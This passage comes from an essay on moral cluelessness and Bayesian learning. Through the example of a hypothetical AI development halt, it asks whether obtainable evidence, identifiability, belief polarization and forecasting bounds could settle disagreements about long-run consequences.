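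Fragility is useful only if evidence that people can get would change the opinion. A reliable message from the year 3000 would transform Ana's opinion of the halt, but that is no reason to fund research. It also matters whether opinions tend to move towards the truth. DiGiovanni replies that we have no direct evidence that our guesses about total consequences do better than chance. Good results in near-term forecasting are some indirect evidence, but he sees no clear way to weigh them against the biases that affect which possibilities occur to us.

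He also argues that anyone who says precise probabilities lead to better decisions is already using a precise standard of "better". That reply works against anybody who offers Good's theorem as a reason to have precise probabilities, since the theorem measures the benefit of evidence using the probabilities in dispute. It is weaker against Lewis, who needs only for our guesses to be slightly better than chance, though nobody has shown whether they are.

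### Difficulty and cluelessness

In *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, Richard Chappell also defends judgment under uncertainty. He grants that it is often extremely hard to tell what would be best, but someone facing a hard question has not yet reached a conclusion and remains open to finding one. He argues that being clueless in the philosophical sense means holding that nobody could realistically form a reasonable judgment on the question, however carefully they investigated it. Chappell thinks it is far too early to make such a strong claim about all future inquiry.

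The definition is stronger than the view DiGiovanni defends. He doesn't think cluelessness has to be permanent, and in Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), an online question-and-answer session, he guessed that we are getting slightly better at predicting long-run outcomes. So he and Chappell agree that inquiry may make progress. They disagree about whether partial progress is worth anything, and in particular whether Ana may act on a best guess while the question is still far from settled.

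Chappell thinks Ana may. In Chappell's view, the complaint that any exact number is arbitrary confuses how a person should settle on a number with which number the evidence supports. The evidence may support a particular number even if nobody can describe a procedure for finding it. Chappell also borrows an example from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Two holidays are so different that you can't rank them, even if $20 is added to either one. Someone seals the tickets in two bags at random and puts $20 in the right-hand bag. It seems obvious that you should take that bag, although you know you would have no preference once you saw both tickets. If so, Ana can have a reason to prefer one option now even if a better informed Ana would be undecided. A critic in the discussion of the essay objects that this goes against deferring to one's idealized self, and adds that an ideal reasoner is not the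 same as someone who has looked in the bags.

Chappell proposes a principle called Value Correlation, which holds that an action's visible short-run value positively predicts its long-run value, which we can't see. Saving a life will more often do good than harm in the long run, and starting a nuclear war will more often do harm, though with many exceptions.

If the principle is true, near-term research bears on S, but perhaps only slightly. Suppose 55% of policies that do good in the short run also do good in the long run, and 55% of those that do short-run harm also do long-run harm. Suppose also that researchers became certain that the halt would prevent accidents over the next ten years and would have no short-run drawbacks. If Ana had no other evidence, she should give S a probability of 0.55, and further research into those ten years could not raise that probability.

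The same critic asked why anyone should trust Chappell's judgment over that of "Anti-Richard", an equally thoughtful person who thinks starting a nuclear war would be good overall, perhaps because the survivors would be more peaceful or because aliens with better values would inherit the region. An Anti-Richard who put the figure at 45% instead of 55% would update in the opposite direction from Chappell on every piece of near-term evidence. If both began with no idea whether the halt would do good in the short run, both would give S a probability of 0.5. Evidence that both accept, raising the chance of short-run good to 90%, would then polarize them, moving Chappell to 0.54 and Anti-Richard to 0.46.

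Chappell answers that no neutral procedure can show whom to trust, here or anywhere else. Someone could equally ask why we should expect the future to resemble the past. We can only examine the claims and judge which are more credible. As an example of a reasonable belief about all of time, Chappell suggests that the inventor of the paperclip probably increased the number of paperclip-shaped objects that will ever exist.

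The critic replies that people have good reason to trust some of their judgments. We can trust the judgment that jumping off a cliff is fatal because people who thought otherwise died. No such process has weeded out bad judgments about the total consequences of nuclear war. The critic has the stronger argument about the halt. The paperclip case is persuasive because almost nothing points the other way, whereas Ana and Ben can each name specific ways the halt could help and ways it could backfire. But the critic's reply doesn't make Anti-Richard's principle as plausible as Chappell's. Historians could check whether policies that did good over ten years also tended to do good after a hundred. If they did, that would be some evidence for Chappell's principle, although a hundred years is a small part of the far future.

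### Agents that learn by acting

Most of this debate consists of people comparing intuitions. *The Learning Trap* (dan.pandori, 2026) instead simulates agents that follow the rival rules. Claude Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the whole essay and its code, and dan.pandori chose the line of argument, read the code and reproduced the results.

In the first model, each of three agents has 500 turns. On each turn, an agent can try one of ten interventions or take a safe option worth exactly zero. The interventions' true values vary around zero, so about half do harm, and each try gives the agent a noisy reading of that intervention's value. One agent is a precise Bayesian. The other two have imprecise credences, with a set of priors whose averages run from −1.5 to +1.5. The defaulter tries an intervention only if every prior in its set gives that intervention a positive expected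 value. The free-picker chooses at random among the options that no other option clearly beats.

Over 300 runs, the precise Bayesian earned about 661 on average and the free-picker about 670, a difference that could be chance. An agent that knew the best intervention from the start would earn roughly 770. The free-picker began with eleven options it could not rank and had narrowed them to one by the end. The defaulter earned 0. Its range for every intervention included negative values, so it always chose the safe option and learned nothing. With this model's settings, seven tries of an intervention with readings averaging 1 would have been enough to make even its most pessimistic prior favorable.

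The second model removes the feedback. An agent chooses once between two actions, one of which does as much good as the other does harm, and never sees the result. Over 200,000 trials, acting on a best guess did no better than flipping a coin. The essay concedes this case to DiGiovanni. However, the setup guarantees this result by making the guess independent of the truth, so the simulation can't show whether our actual guesses are worthless. If the guess had picked the better action just 51% of the time, its average gain would have been about 0.016, eight times the model's margin of error.

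The third model concerns exploration. An agent can stay in a familiar domain that pays 1 per turn, or enter an unfamiliar one once to see what it is like. With probability p the new domain pays 2 per turn for all T turns. Otherwise the agent suffers a single harm of c on its first turn and goes back. Compared with staying at home, exploring gains

p × T − (1 − p) × (c + 1)

This is positive when p is above (c + 1)/(T + c + 1), or roughly c/(T + c). With a harm of 50, p must be above 0.84 if the agent has 10 turns, 0.34 if it has 100, and 0.09 if it has 500. So under the maximality rule, an agent with 500 turns that knows only that p is between 0.15 and 0.9 should still explore, because exploring is better at every value in that range. The essay concludes that people who can't compare two acts may still be able to compare two policies, such as exploring and then adapting versus never getting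 involved.

### DiGiovanni's replies

DiGiovanni first replied that he has never recommended inaction, since his argument doesn't favor doing nothing over any other option. He describes his view correctly, so the defaulter's failure doesn't count against his argument, though it does count against the common reaction of doing nothing until the doubts clear up.

His second reply was that the essay confuses becoming aware of new considerations with becoming aware of all the considerations that could change whether an action does more good than harm. In the third model, one visit reveals everything that matters, but research on the halt would reveal much less. In the earlier example of five undiscovered considerations, today's verdict on the halt had a 50.5% chance of matching the final one. Discovering two of the five and correcting the verdict would raise that chance to 53.2%, and discovering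 four would raise it to 70%. Partial discovery has some value, as dan.pandori insisted in answer, but most of the benefit comes only after nearly all the considerations have been discovered.

How much this matters depends on how long the list of considerations is. A questioner in the *AMA* observed that the considerations people discuss now are mostly more precise versions of those they discussed in 2016, which suggests that the list may be nearly complete. DiGiovanni answered that people often knew of a risk in outline but gave it too little weight until they understood how it could happen.

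The third reply was that nobody knows T. If our beliefs about it are imprecise enough, we can't say whether the eventual benefits of exploring outweigh the harm it might do along the way. In the model, when p is 0.15 and the harm is 50, exploring is worthwhile only if T is more than 289 turns. An agent that explores loses about 28 units if T is 100 and gains about 32 if T is 500. An agent that could say only that T was between 100 and 500 therefore couldn't compare exploring with staying at home.

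This is the most damaging of the three replies to the essay's general conclusion, though an agent with good grounds for thinking that T is above 289 could still ignore it. dan.pandori responded that the remaining disagreement was empirical and asked what DiGiovanni could see tomorrow that would convince him we can know the long-term consequences of our actions. In the *AMA*, DiGiovanni said that even if AI made forecasts a few years ahead much more accurate, he saw no reason to expect the improvement to carry over to the far future with enough precision.

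It is still odd to think that nobody could justify even trying to learn more. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* quotes DiGiovanni's explanation that thinking about an intervention could make it more salient and lead a person to attempt something worse than they otherwise would have. The essay answers that learning can go wrong this way in any area of life, and that people still find sensible ways to learn in other areas. DiGiovanni needs to say why impartial altruism is different. His best answer is probably that in other areas people eventually find out when their learning has misled them.

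Magnus Vinding offers a way to favor learning without claiming it is better under every probability function. Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, describe his proposal, which shared second place in a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Each option has a range of expected values. The score for one option over another is the difference between the midpoints of their ranges divided by the sum of their half-widths. A score of 0 means no preference, and a score of 1 means the ranges no longer overlap. Vinding suggests that research and building up flexible resources might score well.

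Exploration scores about 0.33 over staying at home if p is between 0.15 and 0.9 and T is between 100 and 500, so the agent has some reason to explore. Jesse Clifton, who judged the competition with Mogensen and DiGiovanni, objected that the edges of our ranges are hopelessly fuzzy. The example supports his objection, since the score falls to 0.02 if the possible harm ranges from 50 to 500, and to −0.69 if it ranges up to 5,000. The three judges reported that their minds had not changed significantly. Ana and Ben could use such a score to argue for studying the halt first only if they agreed on how much harm the study itself might do.

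## Whether obtainable evidence bears on the sign

Suppose Ana and Ben agree to study the halt before anyone orders it, with unlimited money and time. The merging theorem guarantees agreement only about events that their evidence settles in the limit. Researchers can measure what a halt does to AI systems and the companies that build them, but it is unclear whether any number of these measurements would show whether the halt's total effect is positive or negative. This is the main disagreement between the optimist and the believer in cluelessness.

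### Questions that data leave open

Statisticians call a question identified if unlimited data of the available kind would answer it. *Bayesian identifiability* (San Martín and González, 2010) discusses a medical question that is not identified. Doctors want to know what share of a population has a disease, but their only test is imperfect and its accuracy is unknown. If 30% of people test positive, the test may be perfect and 30% of people may be ill. But a test that is right 90% of the time, for the ill and the healthy alike, would give the same result if 25% were ill, and so would a test that is right 80% of the time if about 17% were ill. Testing another million people would give a more precise estimate of the share who test positive, but it would not favor any of these explanations.

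Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, define identification exactly. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent if they assign the same probability to every possible set of data. A question is identified if observationally equivalent hypotheses always imply the same answer to it. The doctors' explanations are observationally equivalent but imply different shares of ill people, so the share is not identified.

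The problem remains even with a prior. The likelihood ratio between two observationally equivalent hypotheses is always 1, so evidence never changes a person's odds between them. Joseph Kadane wrote in the 1970s that identification "is a property of the likelihood function" and is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else (quoted in San Martín and González). Dennis Lindley had written in 1971 that a lack of identification causes Bayesians no real difficulty, which is right in the sense that someone with a proper prior can always calculate a posterior. *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models* (Poirier 1998) agrees but adds that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because some quantities will have the same posterior as prior.

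### A study that doubles the disagreement

Let M be the claim that the halt would achieve its near-term aim, which is for researchers to learn how to keep AI systems under human control. Ana and Ben both give M a probability of 0.5, but they disagree about what would follow from it. Ana thinks loss of control is the main way the future could go badly, so she gives S a probability of 0.9 if M is true. Ben fears that a government with perfectly obedient AI would use it to stay in power for centuries, so he gives S only 0.2 if M is true. If M is false, the halt achieves little, and both give S 0.5. Their overall probabilities for S are the ones they started with:

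Ana: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7

Ben: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35

Now suppose that a long series of trials settles M beyond doubt.

| | Ana's probability of S | Ben's probability of S | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trials | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Trials show that M is true | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Trials show that M is false | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

If M is true, the trials double the gap between Ana and Ben. Neither has made a mistake, and they share null sets, since both give positive probability to all four combinations of M and S. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't cover S, because the trials never settle whether S is true. If Ana and Ben also agree about how the trials work, they give every result the same probability from the start, so they have no disagreement about the results to resolve.

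The trials change both people's probabilities for S, but San Martín and González warn against interpreting this as learning about S. When data move someone's opinion on an unidentified question, the person has learned only about the identified question connected to it. Ana has learned about M, and her probability for S given M is still 0.9. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, call this part of a person's opinion an "unrevisable" prior and propose replacing it with a class of priors. If the class ran from Ben's opinion to Ana's, an analyst could honestly report after favorable trials only that the probability of S is between 0.2 and 0.9, which wouldn't help a government decide.

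The trials would also have no value to Ana or Ben in deciding whether to support the halt. Suppose, as before, that a good halt gains 10 units and a bad one loses 10. If M is true, Ana still supports the halt and Ben still opposes it. If M is false, both are indifferent, so neither gains by switching.

### Why agreed forecasts keep the gap open

The two possible gaps after the trials, 0.7 and 0, are equally likely, and their average is 0.35, which is the gap Ana and Ben began with. The same thing happens whenever two people agree on how probable each result is. Let q(e) be the probability they both give to result e, and let a(e) and b(e) be the probabilities that Ana and Ben will give S after seeing it. A Bayesian's present probability is the average of the later ones, so

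a = Σ q(e) × a(e) and b = Σ q(e) × b(e)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

a − b = Σ q(e) × [a(e) − b(e)]

So the expected signed gap after the evidence, counted as negative if Ben ends up above Ana, equals the gap now. The expected size of the gap is at least as large as the present gap, because results that make them swap places add to the size instead of offsetting the other results. A particular result may bring them closer together, but they can't expect the research to do so on average.

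They can expect to get closer if they disagree about what the research will find. The earlier study gives the right verdict on S 80% of the time, so Ana gives a favorable verdict a probability of 0.62 and Ben gives it 0.41. Ana expects the study to raise Ben's probability for S from 0.35 to 0.47 on average, and Ben expects it to lower hers from 0.7 to 0.59. Neither expects their own probability to change on average. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021), in *Information Validates the Prior*, prove more generally that, under certain conditions on how the possible states and signals are ordered, a person expects better information to bring someone else's average estimate closer to the person's own present estimate.

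Before anyone funds research meant to settle the dispute, Ana and Ben could each write down how probable they think each result is. If their forecasts match, they shouldn't expect the research to narrow their disagreement. They would give the same forecasts for trials of M, but probably not for a study of how governments behave once they have more obedient officials or machines.

### Opposite conclusions from the same result

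Nielsen and Stewart show that a finite amount of evidence pushes two people's probabilities in opposite directions, away from each other, exactly when the likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person who starts with the lower probability and above 1 for the other.

The earlier example of two polling experts and four candidates illustrates this. Candidates 1 and 2 belong to one party, and candidates 3 and 4 to the other. The first expert gives the candidates probabilities of 1/6, 1/4, 1/3 and 1/4, and the second gives them 1/2, 1/12, 1/4 and 1/6. The first party therefore has a 5/12 chance of winning according to the first expert, and 7/12 according to the second. Then candidates 1 and 3 win their primaries. The first expert thinks the first party has chosen its weaker candidate, and lowers the party's chance to 1/3. The second thinks it has chosen the strongest candidate in the race, and raises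 the party's chance to 2/3. The likelihood ratio of the primary results, for the first party winning against the second party winning, is 0.7 for the first expert and about 1.43 for the second.

Ana and Ben also meet the condition. For her, M is about 3.9 times as probable if S is true as if it is false, while for him it is about 0.46 times as probable. The two doctors in the earlier example didn't, because both used the same likelihood ratio.

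Jern, Chang and Kemp argue in *Bayesian Belief Polarization* that the same data can't move two people's beliefs in opposite directions if they differ only in their prior for a yes-or-no hypothesis and agree how probable the data are under each answer. A third factor, besides the hypothesis and the data, can make this possible. In one example, two managers learn that an employee scored 50 on an aptitude test. One knows that the maximum is 60 and thinks better of the employee, while the other assumes the score is a percentage and thinks worse. For Ana and Ben, the third factor is what people do with controllable AI.

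This kind of polarization lasts only if nothing settles the third factor or the original question. The managers could look up the maximum score, and the polling experts will soon see who wins the election. Neither remedy is available for S unless something observable shows how controllable AI would affect the far future.

### Evidence whose meaning is in dispute

Ana and Ben might instead consult reports that bear directly on S, while disagreeing slightly about how to interpret them. Liang summarizes the standard result that people expect to agree in the long run if the question is identified and they are certain how the signals relate to it. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even slight uncertainty about the signals can prevent this agreement.

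To adapt their example, suppose Ana and Ben read an endless series of reports, each favorable or unfavorable to S. Ana expects 70% of them to be favorable if S is true and 30% if it is false, give or take one percentage point. Ben expects 75% and 25%, with the same margin. Each also thinks there is a 1% chance that the reports have nothing to do with S, in which case any percentage of favorable reports is equally likely.

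Before reading any reports, Ana and Ben are each about 99% sure of learning the truth and of the other learning nothing. If 70% of the reports are favorable, Ana becomes more than 99.9% sure of S. Ben didn't expect 70% whether S was true or false, so he concludes that the reports are uninformative and stays at 0.35. If 75% are favorable, Ben becomes almost certain of S and Ana stays at 0.7. But in both cases they come to agree about what share of future reports will be favorable. Acemoglu and colleagues' result depends on this difference between predicting signals and knowing what they mean. It doesn't depend on violating absolute continuity, because they assume that people give some probability to every possible frequency of signals. They add that economists judging a policy care about its effect, not about how often future studies of similar policies will report a benefit.

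They also show that two such people's opinions can become very close, stay close for a long time, and then separate once there is enough data to reveal finer differences. In the example, a few dozen reports can't distinguish 70% from 75%, but thousands can. So apparent agreement after a moderate amount of research may not last.

Small doubts don't always have this effect. Under a further technical assumption, agreement survives if people's probabilities fall off as fast as those of a normal distribution as frequencies move away from the ones they expect. It can fail if the probabilities fall off more slowly, as in a Pareto distribution. Ana and Ben would have trouble saying which case describes their doubts about research on AI.

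Bias in the reports can also leave a disagreement unresolved. *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (Suen 2025) models each signal as the sum of the truth, a constant bias of unknown size and random error. With enough data the errors average out, and everyone learns the sum of the truth and the bias, but not how much of it is bias. Suppose developers report that a trial halt reduced serious accidents by 40% on average. Ana had expected a true reduction of 30% and no bias, while Ben had expected a true reduction of 10% and a bias of 10 percentage points. If both are equally unsure about the reduction and the bias, and treat them as independent, each will attribute half of the gap between the reported and expected figures to the reduction and half to the bias. Ana will settle on a true reduction of 35% and Ben on 20%, however long the reports continue. An independent count of accidents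 would identify the bias and settle their disagreement.

*Dimensionality and Disagreement* (Loh and Phelan 2018) studies data with fewer dimensions than the model people use to explain them. Suppose there are many pilot halts, and after each one the public learns only whether neither, one or both of the safety research and the enforcement went well. Research succeeds in 80% of pilots if its methods are sound and 20% if they are not. Enforcement succeeds in 70% if it is sound and 30% if it is not. Ana gives a probability of 0.8 to the research methods being sound and 0.2 to the enforcement being sound, while Ben gives 0.2 and 0.8. If exactly one goes well in the first pilot, Ana gives most of the credit to the research and Ben to the enforcement. Her probability that the research methods are sound rises to 0.84, and his falls to 0.16.

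Loh and Phelan assume that people keep a separate probability for each question and treat the questions as independent after every result. This can make an error permanent. When only the enforcement is sound, exactly one thing will go well in 62% of pilots. Once Ana is nearly certain that the opposite is true, further results will on average make her more certain. A full Bayesian would also keep track of the combinations, and would notice that both things fail in 24% of pilots and both succeed in 14%, the reverse of what Ana's explanation predicts. So the permanent error here is due to people's limited reasoning, and better records and statistics could correct it. They would not help with M and S, because Ana and Ben already reason perfectly there.

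### Which public evidence can polarize

Even perfect Bayesians who agree about what the evidence means can move apart on several questions at once. *Bayesian Polarization* (Danenberg 2026) shows this with an example about economic and immigration policy that also applies to the halt. Suppose Ana and Ben consider two claims, that the halt would do good in the next ten years and that it would do good in the far future. Ana gives each claim a probability of 5/8, and Ben gives each 3/8.

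| | Ana before | Ben before | Ana after | Ben after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both claims true | 3/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Only the first true | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second true | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Both claims false | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Evidence then shows that the two claims are either both true or both false, without showing which. Ana's probability for each claim rises to 3/4 and Ben's falls to 1/4, so they disagree more about both. Establishing Chappell's Value Correlation, which says that short-run value predicts long-run value, would make near-term evidence more relevant to S. But until that evidence arrived, it could also push Ana and Ben further apart, though less than in this example.

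Danenberg works out which public evidence can permanently polarize people, given suitable priors, on two questions whose possible answers are ordered from low to high. The lowest and highest answers to each question must each appear in at least one combination the evidence allows and at least one it rules out. The evidence must not point clearly towards low answers on both questions or high answers on both, and it must not always pair high answers on one question with low answers on the other. If each question has only two answers, the only evidence that qualifies shows that both answers are low or both are high. With more answers, other evidence qualifies too, such as evidence that rules out only the two most extreme combinations.

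There are also limits on how Bayesians can polarize. Baliga, Hanany and Klibanoff proved in 2013 that if everything at issue lies on a single scale from low to high, the same evidence can't shift one person's whole distribution down and another's up. Danenberg extends this to several dimensions, using events that stay true if any answer is replaced by a higher one, such as "the halt does good in at least one respect". No evidence can make a person whose beliefs start lower less confident in all such events and a person whose beliefs start higher more confident in all of them. In the long run, people can't polarize this way even on the smaller set of all events that require high answers to several questions at once. In the table, for example, Ana and Ben both become more confident that the halt would do good in both respects, but the gap between them still doubles, from 1/4 to 1/2.

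### From the halt to the far future

For the halt, we can ask what observations would bear on each step between ordering it and improving the far future.

| Step | What would bear on it | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Developers stop training more capable models | Inspections, records of computer chips, electricity use | Whether anyone has hidden a training run too well |
| Researchers learn to control AI systems | Tests of their new methods on the next generation of models | Whether the methods work on far more capable models |
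| The developers who build the most powerful systems use the methods | Which developers adopt them, and who leads after the halt | Who would have led without the halt |
| Control over those systems leads to good and lasting institutions | How earlier rulers used new powers, and how long their institutions lasted | Whether institutions that rely on AI would behave or last in the same way |
| The far future is better than it would otherwise have been | Nothing direct, since one future is distant and the other never happens | Almost everything, unless a theory connects it to the earlier steps |

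The first two steps are ordinary research questions, and people who disagree about them could reasonably expect to reach agreement. From the third step on, the answer depends partly on what would have happened without the halt. Comparisons with other countries or earlier pauses can help, but nobody can observe the same century both with and without the halt. Acemoglu and colleagues point to a similar problem in game theory, where players can disagree forever about what would happen in situations that their choices never lead to.

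How much evidence about an early step can change someone's probability for the last step depends on how strongly each step influences the next. A step's influence on the next is the probability that the next step succeeds if this one succeeds, minus the probability that it succeeds if this one fails. If each step affects later ones only through the next, the first step's influence on the last is the product of the influences between consecutive steps.

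M is the second step. Its influence on S is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for Ana and 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for Ben. They might agree that the second step's influence on the third is 0.8, and that the third's on the fourth is also 0.8. Ana's influence for the final link would then be 0.625, and Ben's would be about −0.47:

Ana: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.4

Ben: 0.8 × 0.8 × (−0.47) ≈ −0.3

On these figures, Ben thinks that even apparently good institutions would probably make the far future worse if they relied on obedient AI, perhaps because they would prevent later generations from correcting mistakes. If research established that the earlier links were perfectly reliable, M's influence on S would become 0.625 for Ana and −0.47 for Ben, and learning M would drive them further apart than before. Near-term research would still help anyone trying to carry out a halt competently, but researchers would have to study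 the final link to resolve this dispute.

### What a theory of the long run would need

The optimist can reply that scientists often learn about things they can't observe. Astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead because a well-tested theory connects the present positions of the sun, moon and earth to their future positions. If a similar theory connected what we can observe about AI, governments and institutions to the far future, S would be identified after all.

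Suppose Ana and Ben consider two theories of what happens when rulers get more obedient tools. Given M, S has a probability of 0.95 under the hopeful theory and 0.05 under the gloomy one. Ana's 0.9 then corresponds to odds of 17 to 1 in favor of the hopeful theory, and Ben's 0.2 to odds of 1 to 5. Historians now examine ten earlier technologies that strengthened governments, and what they find in each case is 1.6 times as probable under the hopeful theory as under the gloomy one. If the cases are independent, they multiply both people's odds by about 110. Ana's probability for S given M becomes about 0.95 and Ben's about 0.91. The gap shrinks from 0.7 to 0.04, even though nobody has observed the far future.

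The weak point is the assumption that only these two theories deserve consideration. Suppose Ben also takes seriously a mixed theory, which agrees with the hopeful one about every past technology and with the gloomy one about AI. He gives the hopeful and mixed theories 1/6 each and the gloomy theory 2/3, so his probability for S if M is true still starts at 0.2. After the ten cases, it rises only to about 0.49, and no number of similar cases would take it above 0.5. The hopeful and mixed theories make the same predictions about past technologies, so these cases never change his odds between them.

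Ana and Ben could agree to ignore the mixed theory. *Identifying Assumptions and Research Dynamics* (2024) studies communities of researchers who make assumptions like this because they couldn't otherwise answer their questions. Once everyone accepts the assumptions, the evidence alone determines the long-run answer, which helps the community reach a consensus. But researchers who adopt an assumption for convenience may later take it too seriously and end up with strong, mistaken beliefs that the economist Charles Manski calls "incredible certitude".

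San Martín and González give an example in which researchers take measurements whose average reveals the size of an unknown number but not its sign. If the researchers rule out negative numbers from the start, the data identify the number completely, but its sign comes entirely from that assumption.

A useful theory of the long run would therefore need support for the claim that AI resembles the cases that tested the theory. It would also have to predict what we should observe if AI differed from those cases. For example, the hopeful and mixed theories might predict different behavior from governments as they replace officials with AI systems, and early cases could then help distinguish the theories. Astronomers face mixed theories too, such as one on which gravity changes next century, but they have no reason to give that theory much weight. Ben has a better reason to take his mixed theory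 seriously, because every past ruler depended on soldiers and officials who could refuse to obey, and a ruler with enough obedient AI would not.

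## Whether the evidence arrives before the decision

Suppose Ana and Ben do find evidence that bears on S, such as early cases in which the hopeful and mixed theories predict different behavior from governments, and they agree on how much each case should count. The merging theorem then applies to their dispute. But the governments considering the halt have to choose by some date, so the speed of learning matters as much as its direction.

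### How many observations it would take

Suppose that every observation favors S and is 1.1 times as probable if S is true as if S is false. Ben's odds start at 7 to 13. To reach a probability of 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, he must multiply his odds by about 35.3. Since ln 35.3 / ln 1.1 is about 37.4, he needs 38 observations. If the likelihood ratio is only 1.01, he needs 359.

| Likelihood ratio of each observation | Ben passes 0.5 | Ana reaches 0.95 | Ben reaches 0.95 |
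|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 7 | 23 | 38 |
| 1.01 | 63 | 211 | 359 |

Ana's odds stay 4.33 times Ben's. When Ben reaches a probability of 0.95, Ana is at nearly 0.99. With one observation a month, they would reach these probabilities in about three years if each observation multiplied their odds by 1.1, and in about thirty years if it multiplied them by 1.01.

Governments might care more about when Ben's probability for S passes 0.5. If a good halt would do as much good as a bad one would do harm, he will support the halt from that point on, and he and Ana will agree about what to do long before they agree about S.

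These figures are the best case, because weak evidence is usually mixed. Suppose a favorable observation multiplies a person's odds by 1.1 and an unfavorable one divides them by 1.1. Both ratios are correct only if about 52.4% of observations are favorable when S is true. Ben needs 38 more favorable observations than unfavorable ones. Since favorable observations outnumber unfavorable ones by an average of only one per 21 observations, he should expect to need 798 observations, which would take more than 66 years at one a month. With a ratio of 1.01, the evidence would be about a tenth as strong, and he would need about 72,000 observations, roughly ninety times as many.

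### A limit on how often a forecaster can be wrong

A more general result limits how long a forecaster who gave the truth some weight at the start can keep making bad forecasts of the next observation. In *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors*, Lattimore, Hutter and Sunehag (2013) credit it to Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1978. Game theorists also use it, and Mailath and Samuelson (2013) give a short derivation in *Reputations in Repeated Games*.

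The result measures error by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the true probabilities of the possible outcomes are p(x) and a forecaster announces q(x), the divergence is

D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) × ln[p(x)/q(x)]

The ratio inside the logarithm is an outcome's true probability divided by the probability the forecaster gave it. The divergence is the average of that logarithm and is zero only when the forecast is exactly right. If a coin is certain to land heads and the forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69.

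If the forecaster gives the true process P a prior weight of w and divides the rest among other hypotheses, the forecaster's probability for any record of observations is a weighted average across all of them. It is therefore at least w times the record's probability under P. This means the probability under P is never more than 1/w times the forecaster's, so the divergence for the whole record is at most ln(1/w), however long the record grows.

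The probability of a record is the product of the probabilities of its successive observations, and a logarithm turns a product into a sum. The divergence for the record is therefore the sum of the expected divergences of all the next-step forecasts, D₁, D₂ and so on:

E[D₁] + E[D₂] + E[D₃] + … ≤ ln(1/w)

The forecaster's total error has a fixed limit. Whenever a forecast is badly wrong, the next observation tends to surprise the forecaster, and Bayes' rule then moves weight towards the truth.

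Pinsker's inequality implies that a forecast whose total variation distance from the truth is at least 0.1 has a divergence of at least 2 × 0.1², or 0.02. A forecaster who gave the truth a 1% chance (w = 0.01) has a divergence budget of ln 100, or about 4.61, and so should expect to be off by 0.1 or more in at most about 230 periods (4.61/0.02). For someone who gave it one chance in a million, the limit is about 690 periods, only three times as many. This supports the optimist's view, since even extreme initial doubt adds a limited number of such periods.

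The actual number is often far below the limit. If a coin has two heads, a forecaster who starts by giving that a 1% chance, and a 99% chance to the coin being fair, will be off by 0.1 or more for only nine tosses. The early errors are so large that they quickly use up the total error allowed. Smaller errors last longer. If the true chance of heads is 0.61 and the forecaster again starts at 99 to 1 in favor of a fair coin, the forecasts will be off by at least 0.1 for around 130 tosses on average.

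A limit that holds with high probability is weaker than one that holds only on average. A result that Lattimore and colleagues report implies that the forecaster in the first example has at least a 95% chance of being that far off in no more than about 1,060 periods. They also point out that the forecaster can't calculate the present error without knowing the truth. They construct upper limits on this error from the observations, but these depend on the prior weight of the truth, which the forecaster usually doesn't know either.

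The budget grows with the number of observations if the forecaster spreads probability smoothly over a continuous range, as Ben does over a coin's possible chances of heads. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter 2007) gives a version for such cases in which the growth is logarithmic. For a coin whose chance of heads is 0.6, Ben's total divergence is at most about 3.2 after 1,000 tosses and 6.7 after a million.

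The result changes more seriously if the truth is not among the forecaster's hypotheses. According to *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (2020), the forecaster's total loss is then at most the loss of any hypothesis on the list plus a constant that depends on that hypothesis's prior weight. The forecaster will do almost as well as the best hypothesis on the list, but may still be badly wrong every year if that hypothesis is.

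Other published results on speed are similar. Gossner and Tomala (2008), in *Entropy bounds on Bayesian learning*, use the divergence for the whole record to limit the average error over a stretch of time. With a weight of 0.01 on the truth, an argument of this kind keeps the average error below about 0.15 over the first 100 periods and 0.05 over the first 1,000. Sandroni and Smorodinsky (1999), in *The speed of rational learning*, proved that under absolute continuity weak merging occurs at a rate of 1/√t, except at a vanishing share of times. At that rate, halving an error takes four times as many observations. They also proved that absolute continuity must hold if weak merging occurs as fast as 1/t. Ana and Ben's forecasts of the bent coin converged at this faster rate, since they differed by 6/(10 + n). A rate alone doesn't determine when the error will be small enough, because it doesn't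 specify the size of the initial error.

### Why the limit covers only the next observation

Suppose Ben gives a weight of 0.01 to the true theory, on which institutions that rely on obedient AI work well for 300 years and then collapse, and 0.99 to a theory on which they never collapse. The two theories make identical forecasts for the first 300 years, so his year-ahead forecasts for that period are perfect and he uses up none of his budget. But the observations from those years don't change his odds between the theories, so on the last day of the 300th year, the total variation distance between his opinion about the whole future and the truth is still 0.99. The collapse then uses up his entire budget of 4.61 at once.

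The limit therefore holds in this example, but it does not help Ben foresee the collapse. It restricts how many next-step forecasts can be bad but does not determine when the bad ones occur. A long run of good forecasts may only mean that the rival theories' predictions have not yet differed.

Forecasting further ahead raises the limit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that such results extend easily from one step to several, and Hutter reports that forecasts several steps ahead also converge to the truth. But if each forecast covers the next 100 observations, every observation falls within up to 100 forecasts, so the budget must be 100 times as large and the limit of 230 periods becomes 23,000. S requires a forecast of the whole future, for which this method gives no finite limit.

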